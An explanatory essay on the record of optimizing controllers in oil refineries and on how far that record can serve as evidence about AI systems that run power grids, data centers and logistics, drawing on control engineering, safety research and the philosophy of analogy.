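# Limits of the Refinery Control Record as an Analogy for AI Infrastructure

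## What is the refinery control record?

An oil refinery turns crude oil into gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and other products. Since the 1970s, refiners have used computers to adjust their plants minute by minute to run them as profitably as possible. This usually means running close to the limits of the equipment and the product specifications. The refinery control record is the accumulated experience with these optimizing controllers, including the benefits, the failures, the accidents, and the cases where operators switched the controllers off. People now use this record as an analogy for AI systems that run power grids, data centers and logistics networks. Some find the comparison reassuring, and others see it as a warning.

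### Units and layers of control

A refinery consists of units, each a set of vessels, furnaces, pumps and pipes that performs one step of the work. Some units only separate mixtures. A distillation column, for example, sorts a mixture by boiling point, and pipes at different heights draw off the products. Other units change the molecules themselves. Penn State's *An Overview of Refinery Products and Processes* distinguishes the two processes as separation and conversion. One conversion unit is the fluid catalytic cracker, which the US Energy Information Administration describes in *Fluid catalytic cracking is an important step in producing gasoline* (2012). A hot, sand-like catalyst flows almost like a liquid between two vessels, a reactor and a regenerator. In the reactor, the catalyst breaks the large molecules of heavy oil into smaller ones that make gasoline, and carbon settles on it.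 In the regenerator, the carbon burns off and reheats the catalyst, which carries the heat back to the reactor.

Changing one thing in such a unit changes several others. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes a representative problem on the regenerator, which is to hold two temperatures and the composition of the flue gas on target by adjusting the flows of fresh oil, recycled oil and air. An operator adjusting each flow by hand would find it hard to keep all three measurements on target.

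Refiners therefore stack their controls in layers that work at different speeds. The basic loops at the bottom act about once a second. Each pairs one measurement with one valve and holds the measurement at a target, called the set-point. If the flow of steam falls below its set-point, for example, the loop opens the steam valve a little. Above the loops, model predictive control (MPC) acts about once a minute and moves the set-points of many loops together. Next, a unit optimizer runs about once an hour and calculates the most profitable steady state for its unit. At the top, a plant-wide optimizer runs about once a day and sets what each unit should contribute to the refinery. Qin and Badgwell give these intervals for a typical plant, but individual controllers depart from them. Refiners mostly speak of advanced process control (APC), the industry's wider name for control above the basic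 loops. In refineries, APC mostly means MPC.

Prices enter at the top of this stack and affect the valves at the bottom. In *Question 49*, a 2017 panel discussion published by AFPM, the American refiners' trade association, Eric Légaré of the Martinez refinery in California considered a sudden rise in the diesel margin. The refiner can draw more diesel from the crude column by cutting deeper into the heavier oil, but the heavier diesel may wear out the catalyst in the next unit before its planned replacement. Légaré advised asking that unit's engineers first, though he added that margins are sometimes strong enough to pay for an unplanned shutdown and new catalyst. So some limits in a refinery are economic, and a refiner may sensibly choose to exceed them and pay for the consequences, while others protect the equipment and the people near it.

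### One cycle of model predictive control

MPC uses a model to predict how the plant will respond, chooses the best sequence of moves within limits, makes the first move and recalculates. In an early refinery application, described in *Model Predictive Heuristic Control* (Richalet, Rault and colleagues, 1978), a computer ran the distillation column downstream of a catalytic cracker. The controller adjusted the outflows of the heavy and light products to hold two temperatures, which stood in for the products' quality. It also had to keep the liquid level on an internal pan within limits, and it recalculated every three minutes. By 2003 a single refinery controller could move 50 or more set-points and keep more than 150 measurements within limits, according to *The future of advanced process control promises more benefits and sustained value* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003). Its author worked for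 Aspen Technology, a leading vendor of such controllers.

Qin and Badgwell worked out a representative cycle from the products then on the market. It runs as follows.

1. The controller reads the measurements, the valve positions and a status signal for each instrument.
2. It compares its earlier prediction with the actual measurement and corrects its forecasts by the difference. If the model predicted 250 degrees and the thermometer reads 252, the controller adds 2 degrees to every later prediction. This assumes that whatever caused the gap will persist.
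3. It works out what it can control in this cycle. An operator may have taken over one valve by hand, and another may already be fully open, so that it can move only one way. The controller also has to give up impossible demands. Temperatures at neighboring heights in a column rise and fall almost together, and any attempt to steer them separately would throw the valves about.
4. It calculates the best resting point for the plant within the limits, using the targets from the optimizer above it. In some products this calculation is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are straight-line relations. The solution then lies at a corner, where several limits meet.
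5. It plans a sequence of moves that will take the plant to that resting point. For each candidate plan it adds up four penalties: for outputs that stray from their desired path, for broken output limits, for inputs that end up away from their targets, and for abrupt moves. It picks the plan with the lowest total.
6. It makes the first move of the plan, throws the rest away, and starts again with fresh measurements.

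The fourth step explains much of the refinery record. A controller of this type ends up at the limits because the optimum is there, not because of recklessness or bad tuning. This holds at least whenever more of something valuable is always better until a limit is reached.

A constraint is a limit that the controller is designed to keep a variable within. Limits on the valves are hard, meaning that no plan may break them. Limits on temperatures, pressures and product qualities are often soft, because after a large disturbance there may be no plan that satisfies them all, and the controller then breaks them by as little as it can. Qin and Badgwell rank preventing constraint violations first among the controller's objectives, ahead of every economic target. The controller's success depends on its forecasts, and the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* warns that inaccurate predictions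 can make matters worse. In most refinery applications, the forecasts come from an empirical model that engineers fit to tests on the running plant.

Richalet's group at the French company ADERSA and a group at Shell Oil developed this method independently in the 1970s. Shell engineers first applied their version in 1973, and Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker presented it in 1979 as dynamic matrix control, with a furnace as their example. Qin and Badgwell found the basic idea already in a 1967 textbook on optimal control, which describes measuring the state of a system, computing a plan, using the first part of the plan and then measuring again. Industry made the idea work on operating units because it needed a way to handle constraints. The control theory of the 1960s had done well in aerospace but generally left constraints out, and a refinery's most profitable operating point often lies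 where they intersect.

### Why MPC pays

Richalet and colleagues divided plant control into four levels, from the servo-valves at level 0 to production planning at level 3. They wrote that the economic benefits of levels 0 and 1, where a controller keeps variables at their set-points, are usually negligible in practice, so steadier control rarely pays for itself through a steadier product alone. The gain comes at level 2, where somebody chooses the set-points, because a steadier plant can have better ones.

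In the paper's argument, a product must meet a minimum quality. Because quality fluctuates, the operator aims far enough above the minimum that the product passes in "all cases", by which the paper means 95%. Quality above the minimum costs money and earns nothing. If a better controller reduces the fluctuation, the operator can aim lower and the product will pass just as often. On the refinery column, the new controller cut the variance of both temperatures to a quarter, which halves the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). The refinery then moved the set-points and made more of its most valuable product, light gas, for an estimated gain of $150,000 a year.

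The industry has repeated the argument ever since. In the AFPM discussion, Darwin Logerot, an engineer at the control company ProSys, compared the ordinary operator to a driver who keeps the car between the ditches, and MPC to "driving at the edge of the ditch without falling in". He said profits are higher closer to the edge. The Oil & Gas Journal article put the average benefit of an application as roughly equivalent to 3–5% more capacity. That figure comes from a vendor, but it is consistent with the fact that refiners kept buying.

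An invented example makes the mechanism exact. Suppose that a furnace has a temperature limit of 500 degrees, and that the temperature varies around its target in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The distance between the target and the limit is the back-off. With a back-off of 1.645 standard deviations, the temperature exceeds the limit 5% of the time:

back-off = 1.645 × standard deviation

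Under the old controls the standard deviation is 4 degrees, so the back-off is 6.6 degrees and the target is 493.4. MPC halves the standard deviation to 2 degrees, which shrinks the back-off to 3.3 degrees and raises the target to 496.7. The furnace still spends only 5% of its time above the limit, so by the usual measure the refiner can run it 3.3 degrees hotter with no added risk.

This is close to how engineers justify such projects. Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, reviewed the formulas in common use and found that estimators typically assume a 50% cut in either the variance or the standard deviation. Several guides recommend the 5% figure for plants that often break their limits, and Muske and Finegan remark that nobody gives a reason for it. They also tried the formulas on a real distillation column that had to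 deliver ethanol of at least 74% purity by weight. Under the old controls, with an operator adjusting the column by hand, purity averaged 79.8% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and it fell below the minimum 4.2% of the time. Under improved control the standard deviation was 0.26 points and the average 74.5%, and purity fell below the minimum 4.3% of the time. The distance to the limit had shrunk from 5.8 points to about half a point while the rate of violation hardly moved. (The second test lasted only 90 minutes, so the match is less impressive than it looks.)

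The furnace does equally well before and after MPC as long as its variation doesn't change. But an unforeseen problem, such as a faulty thermometer, could shift the temperature by 5 degrees. If the thermometer drifts until it reads 5 degrees low, the controller will keep the reading at its target while the furnace runs 5 degrees hotter. Qin and Badgwell found that the MPC products of their time generally did not detect a sensor that drifted within its normal range. With this shift, the average true temperature would be 498.4 degrees before MPC and 501.7 degrees after.

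| | Before MPC | With MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4 degrees | 2 degrees |
| Back-off from the 500-degree limit | 6.6 degrees | 3.3 degrees |
| Time above 500, normal operation | 5% | 5% |
| Time above 500, after the shift | about 35% | about 80% |
| Time above 502, after the shift | about 19% | about 44% |
| Time above 508, after the shift | about 0.8% | about 0.08% |

Engineers normally set a control limit some way short of the point where damage begins, so a plant can exceed the limit without an accident. The jump from 35% to 80% therefore does not settle the case against the tighter target. The margin is the whole distance from where the plant runs to the point where damage begins, and the back-off is only the part below the limit. The last two rows of the table show why the rest of the margin matters. If the furnace tubes begin to fail at 502 degrees, the shift is much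 more dangerous with MPC than without it. If they begin to fail at 508, the furnace with MPC is safer by a factor of ten, because its temperature almost never strays that far from its average. The risk is the same with or without MPC if they begin to fail at 505 degrees, which is the limit plus the size of the shift.

The same improvement in control can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether the margin between the limit and the point of damage is larger than the unexpected disturbance. (The very small percentages are unreliable because real plants do not follow the bell curve far from the middle. The distribution of purity in Muske and Finegan's column, for example, had two peaks under manual control.) A refiner who knows the margin can calculate whether the danger rises or falls. The economic formulas do not require this calculation, because they include the limit and the spread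 but not the point of damage.

### Protection layers, migration and drift

What happens beyond the limit depends first on independent protection layers, which are safeguards, such as automatic trips or relief valves, that work even if the controller fails. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), in *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, requires that neither the initiating event nor the action of any other layer impair the safeguard. By this definition, an MPC controller cannot count as a protection layer against its own mistakes. The standard example of a protection layer is a pressure relief device. GE Vernova's *Safeguards and IPLs* describes how the device opens when pressure in a vessel changes abnormally and stays open until the pressure falls below the device's setting. It needs no instruction from the controller. AIChE's seven required attributes go beyond design and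 include validation, maintenance and audit, security against unauthorized access, and control over later changes, so a relief valve that nobody has inspected for years may not qualify. When the layers work, a plant can survive many control errors, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how much of a good safety record is due to the controller.

People also change safeguards and limits over the years. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) proposed an explanation of how this happens that safety researchers still use. Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades on industrial risk at the Risø laboratory in Denmark, pictured an organization as moving within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the edge of safe performance. Management pushes away from economic failure by cutting costs, and staff look for the way of working that takes the least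 effort. Both pressures push toward the third boundary, and day-to-day experiments move the work there step by step, which Rasmussen called migration toward the boundary. Having several layers of defense can make this worse, because nothing visible happens when one person violates one of them. He cited, among other disasters, the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where people in separate departments had each saved time or money in their own work and none of them could see the whole. His evidence came largely from accident investigations, so organizations that felt the same pressures and stopped in time are missing from it. A later simulation study, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the movement he described. This confirms that the idea is coherent, but a model built on the idea cannot show how often plants behave that way.

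Practical drift is a related but distinct idea. Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, defines it in *Friendly Fire* as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He developed the idea from a single case, recounted in ISHN's *Catch the invisible drift*, in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 peacekeepers. Drift can happen without pressure from management. People find that a rule does not fit their work, adapt it, and come to regard the adaptation as normal, while others still assume that everybody follows the rule. A refinery can also have migration without drift. If managers properly review a limit, approve a less cautious one and enter it in the procedures, practice matches the written procedure, but the plant is still nearer the boundary.

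### Two readings of the record

On the reassuring reading, refineries have already done what worries people about AI. For about fifty years they have let optimizers run flammable, high-pressure processes near their limits, in thousands of applications, and the practice became routine because it went well. The optimizers made plants steadier, and therefore safer in that respect, and took over work that people did badly. Richalet and colleagues report that operators at one plant had spent most of their time on a level limit, a task the paper calls dull but dangerous, and that after some months with the controller they would never have accepted going back. Even Rasmussen offers some support for this reading. He thought that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a large compulsory margin, because large margins tend to erode unpredictably under pressure. When an optimizer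 has explicit limits, somebody at least has to write them down.

The warning reading accepts that the plants became steadier, but holds that their owners used the steadiness to run closer to the limits. The usual justification for a controller assumes that the rate of violations stays constant and that the whole improvement is used to move the target nearer the limit, as in the furnace example. Richard Cook, a researcher on failure in complex systems, states the general claim as the Law of Stretched Systems: "every system is continuously stretched to operate at its new capacity" (lecture slides, 2015). On this view, every better sensor or model is used to raise throughput. Control Global's *Extending Process Control Benefits Analysis Tips*, a trade article, offers some support. It describes the extra margin that operators impose after an incident, or because they do not fully understand the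 process, as "a neglected opportunity", and suggests that removing it may bring in more than reducing the variation does. Operators' caution after an incident may well be excessive, but it may also be the only sign in the control room of something the model leaves out.

Much of the disagreement is about what lies beyond the limit. If the constraints stay where careful engineers put them, an optimizer can use up only the back-off, and the reassuring reading is stronger whenever the room beyond the limit exceeds the surprises. If success with the controller leads people to move the constraints as well, the back-off is only the first margin lost. The 1978 paper has an example that fits either possibility. One distillation column at a vinyl chloride plant had a minimum outflow of 45 tonnes an hour. The new controller kept the column steady, and Richalet and colleagues write that this, together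 with the "security feeling" it gave, allowed the plant to reconsider its specifications after a few months. Over about a year, the plant lowered the minimum in steps to 32 tonnes, and the column used some 15% less steam, saving about $120,000 a year. The change may have removed padding that had never protected anything. It may also have been the first year of a longer shift in the constraints, and the steam saving would be the same in either case.

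## When does a record from one industry count as evidence about another?

Anyone who uses the refinery record to draw a conclusion about a power grid or a data center is arguing by analogy, whichever reading of the record is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such an argument, in which one system (the source) resembles another (the target) in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Nobody has found a general rule that separates good arguments of this form from bad ones, but philosophers and statisticians have identified several specific ways such arguments fail.

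### Which similarities matter

The standard terms come from the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Mary Hesse. Known similarities between the source and the target make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target, and at first it includes the argument's conclusion. For example, a refinery's MPC can be compared with an optimizer that schedules power stations. Both seek the best value of some objective within explicit limits, which is part of the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes the fact that a refiner can shut down a unit that is not running properly, whereas a grid operator has to keep supplying customers. The distance between the limits and the point of damage is often neutral, because nobody has measured it in the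 new system.

Counting similarities and differences is not enough to show whether a record from one industry is evidence about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one color tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support life. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold hinders life. A data center's cooling plant has pumps, valves and temperature limits like a refinery's, but these similarities don't help until we know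 which features produced the refinery's results.

Hesse therefore required that, within the source, the shared features be causally linked to the feature inferred in the target. She also rejected any analogy whose target lacks something essential to how the source works. Physicists had long understood heat by analogy with a flowing fluid, and on her view the analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Critics find her conditions too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to points.

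*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) gives a looser test. It starts with an explicit account of how the result came about in the source. The features essential to that account are the critical factors. The target passes if it has at least one of them and is not known to lack any. A pass means only that the conclusion deserves investigation. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, had respectable grounds for comparing the light from atoms with the sound of a tuning fork, but the idea failed. The test is also easier to pass when people know less, since a critical factor that nobody has checked doesn't count against the target. This makes the test reasonable for choosing research topics but too weak for deciding whether to connect an optimizer to a substation.

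### Four claims in one record

Bartha's test needs a single, definite result to explain, and "fifty years of optimizers in refineries" is not one. The refinery argument contains at least four claims, and each has its own causes. (How well the refineries themselves bear out the claims is a separate matter.)

The first claim, Pull, is that optimizers use steadiness to operate nearer the limits. This happens because the objective keeps improving until a limit is reached and the owner profits from the improvement. The philosopher John Norton, whose theory Bartha was criticizing, holds that a good analogical argument rests on some fact that covers both systems. Galileo, for example, saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred mountains, because sunlight casts shadows in the same way on the moon and on the earth. Pull rests on such a fact, since a linear program's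 best solution can be found at a corner of its limits whether the program describes a distillation column or a fleet of trucks. This part of the claim therefore hardly depends on how closely AI infrastructure resembles a refinery. The part about the owner is less certain, since an owner could choose to keep the old margin.

Containment is the claim that running nearer the limits did not visibly raise accident rates. No single fact of the kind Norton describes supports it. Automatic trips, slow processes, inspectors, careful engineers or luck could each explain the result, and people who disagree about the cause will also disagree about which targets pass Bartha's test. If automatic trips were the cause, a system without them fails the test. The claim covers only visible increases because a rise that nobody could have detected would leave the same record.

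The decay claim is that controllers lose value without upkeep. The plant changes while the model stays fixed, so the claim should also hold wherever a fixed model controls a changing system. A controller that keeps learning might avoid this form of decay but decay in other ways.

Restraint is the claim that operators restrict or switch off controllers they distrust. For this to happen in another industry, operators must notice that something is wrong, have the authority to intervene, and be able to run the system without the controller.

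The claims also affect one another. Restraint weakens Pull, because a controller that operators have switched off does not hold a plant at its limits. If Pull transfers to a new system without Restraint, that system will spend more time near its limits than refineries did, and refinery accident rates will reflect a milder exposure than the new system faces. The record is reassuring only if Containment transfers, and it is a warning only if Pull transfers and Containment does not, which is quite possible because the two have different causes.

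### The extrapolator's circle

Checking whether a target has the critical factors means studying the target, and this leads to a difficulty that the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, quotes Steel's statement that one has to establish that the two systems are alike in the relevant respects "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target". *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a schematic case. Suppose that in one population X causes Z and Z causes Y. To be sure that the same mechanism operates in a second population, a researcher might check both links there. But then the researcher would know that X causes Y in the second population without needing the first. Likewise, an engineer who knew exactly how a grid's protection would respond to every mistake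 by its optimizer would not need evidence from refineries.

Steel's answer is that a partial comparison can be enough if it looks in the right place. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mold, which cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many of those people also carried hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and a trial on humans was out of the question. Researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all of them. In the second phase mice detoxified it very effectively, and rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the cells of living rats. The rat was therefore the better model, and nobody had to trace the whole process in a human being. Steel recommends comparing the late stages, through which every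 effect has to pass, because any important difference upstream will show up there. (Khosrowi notes that another philosopher, Julian Reiss, doubts that the aflatoxin researchers really escaped the circle.)

For Containment, the late stage is the protective device. An excursion has to get past that device to do damage, whatever the optimizer did and why. An engineer can test whether a data center's trip acts with the controller disconnected by sending it a false high-temperature signal. This requires no knowledge of how the optimizer makes decisions. A failure would be decisive, but a pass would be weaker evidence because real excursions may be faster than the test signal or of a different kind.

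Khosrowi objects that Steel's method suits some questions better than others. The aflatoxin researchers were explaining cancers that had already occurred, whereas policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something not yet tried in the target. His example is free bed nets against malaria, which people in some places use for fishing. Before anyone hands out nets in a new region, researchers cannot learn from local statistics how people there will use them. They can still test parts of the mechanism, such as whether the insecticide works on local mosquitoes, and they can ask people what they would do, though people may be overconfident about how they will behave. Pull is therefore fairly easy to check where an optimizer has run for some years, because the operating points either moved toward the limits or stayed put. Where the optimizer is still a plan, the evidence for Restraint is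 largely operators' predictions of their own behavior.

### The transport formula

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, two computer scientists, complained that the literature on such inferences consisted mostly of "threats", meaning explanations of what might go wrong. Somebody who lists threats looks prudent, while somebody who states the assumptions under which a result would carry over invites attack. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out to state the assumptions. In their simplest example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and the question is what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

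P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z

Here y is the outcome, x the treatment and z the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and "do" means that somebody sets x rather than just observing it. The formula adds up the effect in each age group from the source, weighted by the size of that group in the target.

Now let x be a violation of a limit, y be harm, and z be whether the unit has an independent trip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm follows 1% of violations in units with a trip and 10% in units without one. Suppose also that 95% of refinery units have trips but only 40% of the target systems do, and that systems with and without trips violate their limits equally often.

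| | Share with trips | Share without | Harm per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refineries | 95% | 5% | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45% |
| Target systems | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 10% = 6.4% |

Applying the refinery average unchanged would understate the danger by a factor of more than four, even though a violation in either kind of unit is exactly as dangerous as before.

The calculation holds only if the 1% and the 10% are the same in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim make this assumption explicit in a causal diagram by marking every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. The formula applies if no mark points at the outcome, but nothing transfers if every variable is marked. Khosrowi points out that reweighting can correct for differences in how common a feature is, but not for a feature that works differently, or not at all, in the target.

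Having a trip may also be a proxy for another factor that affects the outcome. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, a trial records language skill but not age, and age determines the response. New Yorkers and Angelenos with the same skill may differ greatly in age, so the effects measured at each skill level in one city do not carry over to the other. Similarly, refinery units with trips may also have staff who test the trips every year. If the testing accounts for much of the 1%, an untested trip in a warehouse will not achieve it.

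Refiners also choose which units get trips. If they leave trips out mainly where a violation does little harm, the 10% comes from the least dangerous units and will be too low for an industry that leaves trips out to save money.

The optimizer may also change the share of systems that have trips. Steel discusses an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that made a second rice crop possible each year. Almost everyone gained at first, but the quicker harvests led landowners to rent machines and stop hiring laborers, and the ties of obligation between rich and poor families broke down. Knowledge of the village before the project was a poor guide to the village after it. Similarly, after an optimizer has performed well for two years, an owner could decide that some trips are a nuisance and remove them. Pearl and Bareinboim's more general formula allows for such changes by using the distribution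 of z after the intervention. If the share of target systems with trips fell from 40% to 20%, harm per violation would rise from 6.4% to 8.2%.

### When the comparison is missing

All of this assumes that somebody knows the 10% figure. If every refinery unit has a trip, the record contains no violations without one, so more refinery data will not supply that figure. This breaks a condition statisticians call positivity, which requires every relevant kind of case in the target to occur in the source as well. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which a single variable separates source and target completely and so cannot be adjusted for. Hospital type is such a variable when researchers apply results from teaching hospitals to community clinics.

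Near-complete coverage also causes problems. Suppose that a refinery database contains 200 violations and that 10 of them (5%) happened in units without trips. If the true rate of harm is 10%, there is still a 35% chance that none of the 10 did any harm. Ten harmless violations are compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%, so they would not prove that trips make no difference. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) addresses a similar gap in medicine, where extending trial results to a wider population is less reliable for Hispanic women with a history of using both amphetamines and benzodiazepines.

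In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) examined methods for applying a trial's results to a population that includes kinds of people missing from the trial data. They used a trial of text messages about testing for sexually transmitted infections. Among men, 53% took a test when the message offered a kit to order online, against 21% when it offered a walk-in appointment. The trial had also included women, but the researchers removed them from the data and then estimated what the messages would achieve at a clinic where 57% of the patients were women. This let them compare each method's estimate with the full data.

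One option is to answer only for the men. For the target systems, this means reporting 1% for the 40% that have trips and leaving out the rest, where most of the danger is. Another is to drop the variable and let men stand in for women, which gives 1% for all the target systems. People do this informally when they say only that optimizers have proved safe in refineries. The third is to use outside knowledge about the missing group, with an honest range of uncertainty. Zivich and colleagues argue that this assumes less than the other two options, which amount to setting the unknown difference at exactly zero. In their comparison, the first two options did not answer the original question accurately, but the third did when they paired it with a well-chosen model.

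In the target systems, the rate of harm from violations without a trip could in principle be anything. If trips make no difference, the overall rate of harm per violation is 1%, and if every violation without a trip does harm, it is 60.4%. If experts on accidents in unprotected equipment put the rate without trips between 5% and 20%, the overall rate lies between 3.4% and 12.4%. That range is useful, but little of it comes from refinery data. Even in the original example, systems without trips account for 6 of the 6.4 percentage points.

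### Why use the analogy at all?

Evidence from the new systems themselves cannot yet replace the refinery record, because it is thin and will stay thin for some time. If 20 AI-run installations each operated for three years without a serious accident, those 60 years of combined operation would still be compatible with a true accident rate of nearly 5% per installation per year, which few owners would accept. Some of the four claims also take longer than three years to test. Decay becomes visible when the plant has changed and the engineers who built the model have left, and a slow movement of the limits may take a decade to appear. The refinery record is long enough to include price shocks, changes of staff and generations of equipment.

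The refinery record is also relevant because it covers real programs, with objectives and constraints, controlling equipment that could burn. Laboratory simulations of AI agents use more modern software, but nobody in them loses money by leaving a margin unused, and no operator has to decide during a night shift whether to switch the controller off.

Sometimes analogy is the only evidence available. For example, archaeologists wanted to know the meaning of marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru. Modern Peruvian potters use similar marks to identify their own work in a shared kiln, and that comparison gave the best answer the archaeologists could get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker, and that several analogies supporting the same conclusion make a stronger argument than one. The refinery record could therefore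 be used alongside records from other industries with long histories of automation to support modest conclusions. Even if Containment turns out not to transfer, the refinery record can justify recording the operating margin before the optimizer starts and checking it again after two years, since the check takes little effort if the worry is misplaced.

Declining to use the analogy would not postpone the choice either, because companies that install an optimizer now already rely on some view of how it will behave near its limits. Zivich and colleagues write that "avoidance of a decision is still a decision" in the clinic, which has to offer its female patients something whether or not the trial included women. An unstated view of the optimizer is also harder to check than a comparison with refineries.

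## How much does the record prove about refineries themselves?

Containment is the claim that running nearer the limits did not visibly raise accident rates. It has to hold for refineries before it can transfer to anything else. Checking it requires knowing how many years optimizers spent holding refinery units near their limits, and how many accidents they contributed to in that time. Both numbers are hard to get. The published counts cover installations, not running time, and most of the figures come from people who sell controllers or services for them. Accident reports need not include what a controller was doing.

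### How many controllers were there?

The usual starting point is the survey by Qin and Badgwell, who began collecting figures from vendors in mid-1999. The vendors reported more than 4,600 MPC applications, over twice as many as five years earlier, and 67% of those they classified by industry were in refining. MPC was clearly ordinary refinery technology by then, so the record covers far more than a few showpiece projects.

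The total is less useful as a measure of exposure because each vendor decided what to count as an application. One might count the controller of a whole chemical plant as a single application, and another might count a car-engine controller that had sold several thousand copies as one. Some applications handled one variable, while the largest, at an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs.

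The survey also leaves out a good deal. Companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont licensed the vendors' software and built controllers themselves, and Eastman Chemical developed its own technology. None of that work is in the total, so the true exposure could be larger than the 4,600 suggests. (Badgwell worked for AspenTech by the time the paper appeared, but the paper is frank about these gaps.)

Other features of the count inflate it. A controller that operators switched off in 1992 and never used again still counts as one application, and its replacement may count as another. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) reports that a second, closely similar MPC project often follows the first within five years, so the same unit could appear twice. Because the total had more than doubled in five years, over half of the applications were at most about five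 years old when the vendors reported them, too new to provide evidence about a controller's tenth year.

### How long did they last?

The 2006 article divides MPC applications into four groups according to what happens after commissioning, when engineers first put the controller into service.

| Share of applications | What happens | Support and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Fail within months | Not stated |
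| 40% | Fail within about three years | Inadequate support, no monitoring |
| 25% | Keep running with reduced benefits | Good support, no monitoring |
| 10% | Deliver increased benefits | Adequate support, online monitoring |

Failure here means that the controller falls out of use or stops paying for itself, not that it causes an accident. The article cites no source for the percentages. David Shook, who wrote it, was chief technical officer of Matrikon. He argues for software that monitors controllers, and a case study of one such product was to follow a week later. Only the group with online monitoring improves in the table. The percentages may well come from long experience, but they are round numbers, and Shook had a commercial reason to think that unmonitored controllers fail.

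Repetition has since made Shook's figures look firmer than they are. Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) reports that plants that do not regularly maintain their models turn off about 65% of projects in the second and third years. It bases that figure on Shook's article, a private communication and a 2008 consultancy report. Since 65% is the sum of Shook's first two groups, the 2020 article does not independently confirm Shook's figures. It also changes the timing, because according to Shook the first group failed within months.

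The same Oil & Gas Journal article gives two more favorable figures. A Shell survey found that APC was running 86% of the time on average, and a study by Solomon, a benchmarking firm, found 77% at ethylene plants. Both figures are second-hand, taken from a 2002 paper by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren in *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*, and the article does not explain how either survey chose its controllers. Ethylene plants are petrochemical plants, not refineries, although they use similar equipment.

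A 65% failure rate within three years seems to conflict with the finding that the average controller runs 86% of the time. Shell helped to invent the method and may look after its controllers unusually well, or Shook's figures may be too pessimistic. But both figures could be right if the surveys left out abandoned controllers. If a company installs 100 controllers, abandons 65 and runs the other 35 for 86% of the time, the average is 86% for the controllers still in use but 30% for all 100.

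### Switched on but idle

A controller can also be on and have little effect on the plant. Every set-point that MPC may move has a lower and an upper limit, and at most sites the operators can change those limits. Suppose an operator lets the controller move the top temperature of a distillation column between 110 and 130 degrees. After a bad night the operator narrows the range to 119 to 121, and nobody widens it again. The controller still runs every minute and finds the most profitable corner of its allowed range, but the operator's limits now set that corner, and it may be well inside the limits of the equipment. Engineers call this clamping the limits, or pinching them in.

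In *Switching off*, Howard Boder, a consultant who installs multivariable controllers, describes visiting a catalytic cracker whose optimizer had been off for quite a while. The control scheme covered the reactor, the regenerator and several distillation units. Over time, the operators had clamped most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the controllers could move, and many of the limits on the plant's outputs, until the optimizer had no freedom left. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with these controllers, and he has seen it in petrochemicals too.

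The industry's standard statistic, the service factor, does not detect clamping. It measures the share of time a controller is switched on, whether or not the controller is doing useful work. Kern calls it "largely meaningless" for that reason in *The unfinished business of multivariable control*, and adds that the typically high values would probably be much lower if companies still counted abandoned applications. The example of the 100 controllers shows the same effect. According to Kern, most sites rely on the service factor alone.

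Allan Kern has a commercial interest in criticizing MPC. He founded APC Performance and holds patents on two methods that compete with conventional MPC, one of which needs no model of the plant. He gives no data for his claim that most installed MPC applications perform poorly, and the claim helps to sell his alternative. His criticism of the statistic is easier to accept because it is a matter of logic, and because people with the opposite interest describe the same thing. Boder and Honeywell both make money from MPC, and a Honeywell engineer co-wrote *Model Predictive Control in Industry* with Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues in 2015. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* found that the industry still had no consistent way to monitor MPC performance. It also cites a Japanese survey in which 33% of users called their response to deteriorating performance a major problem.

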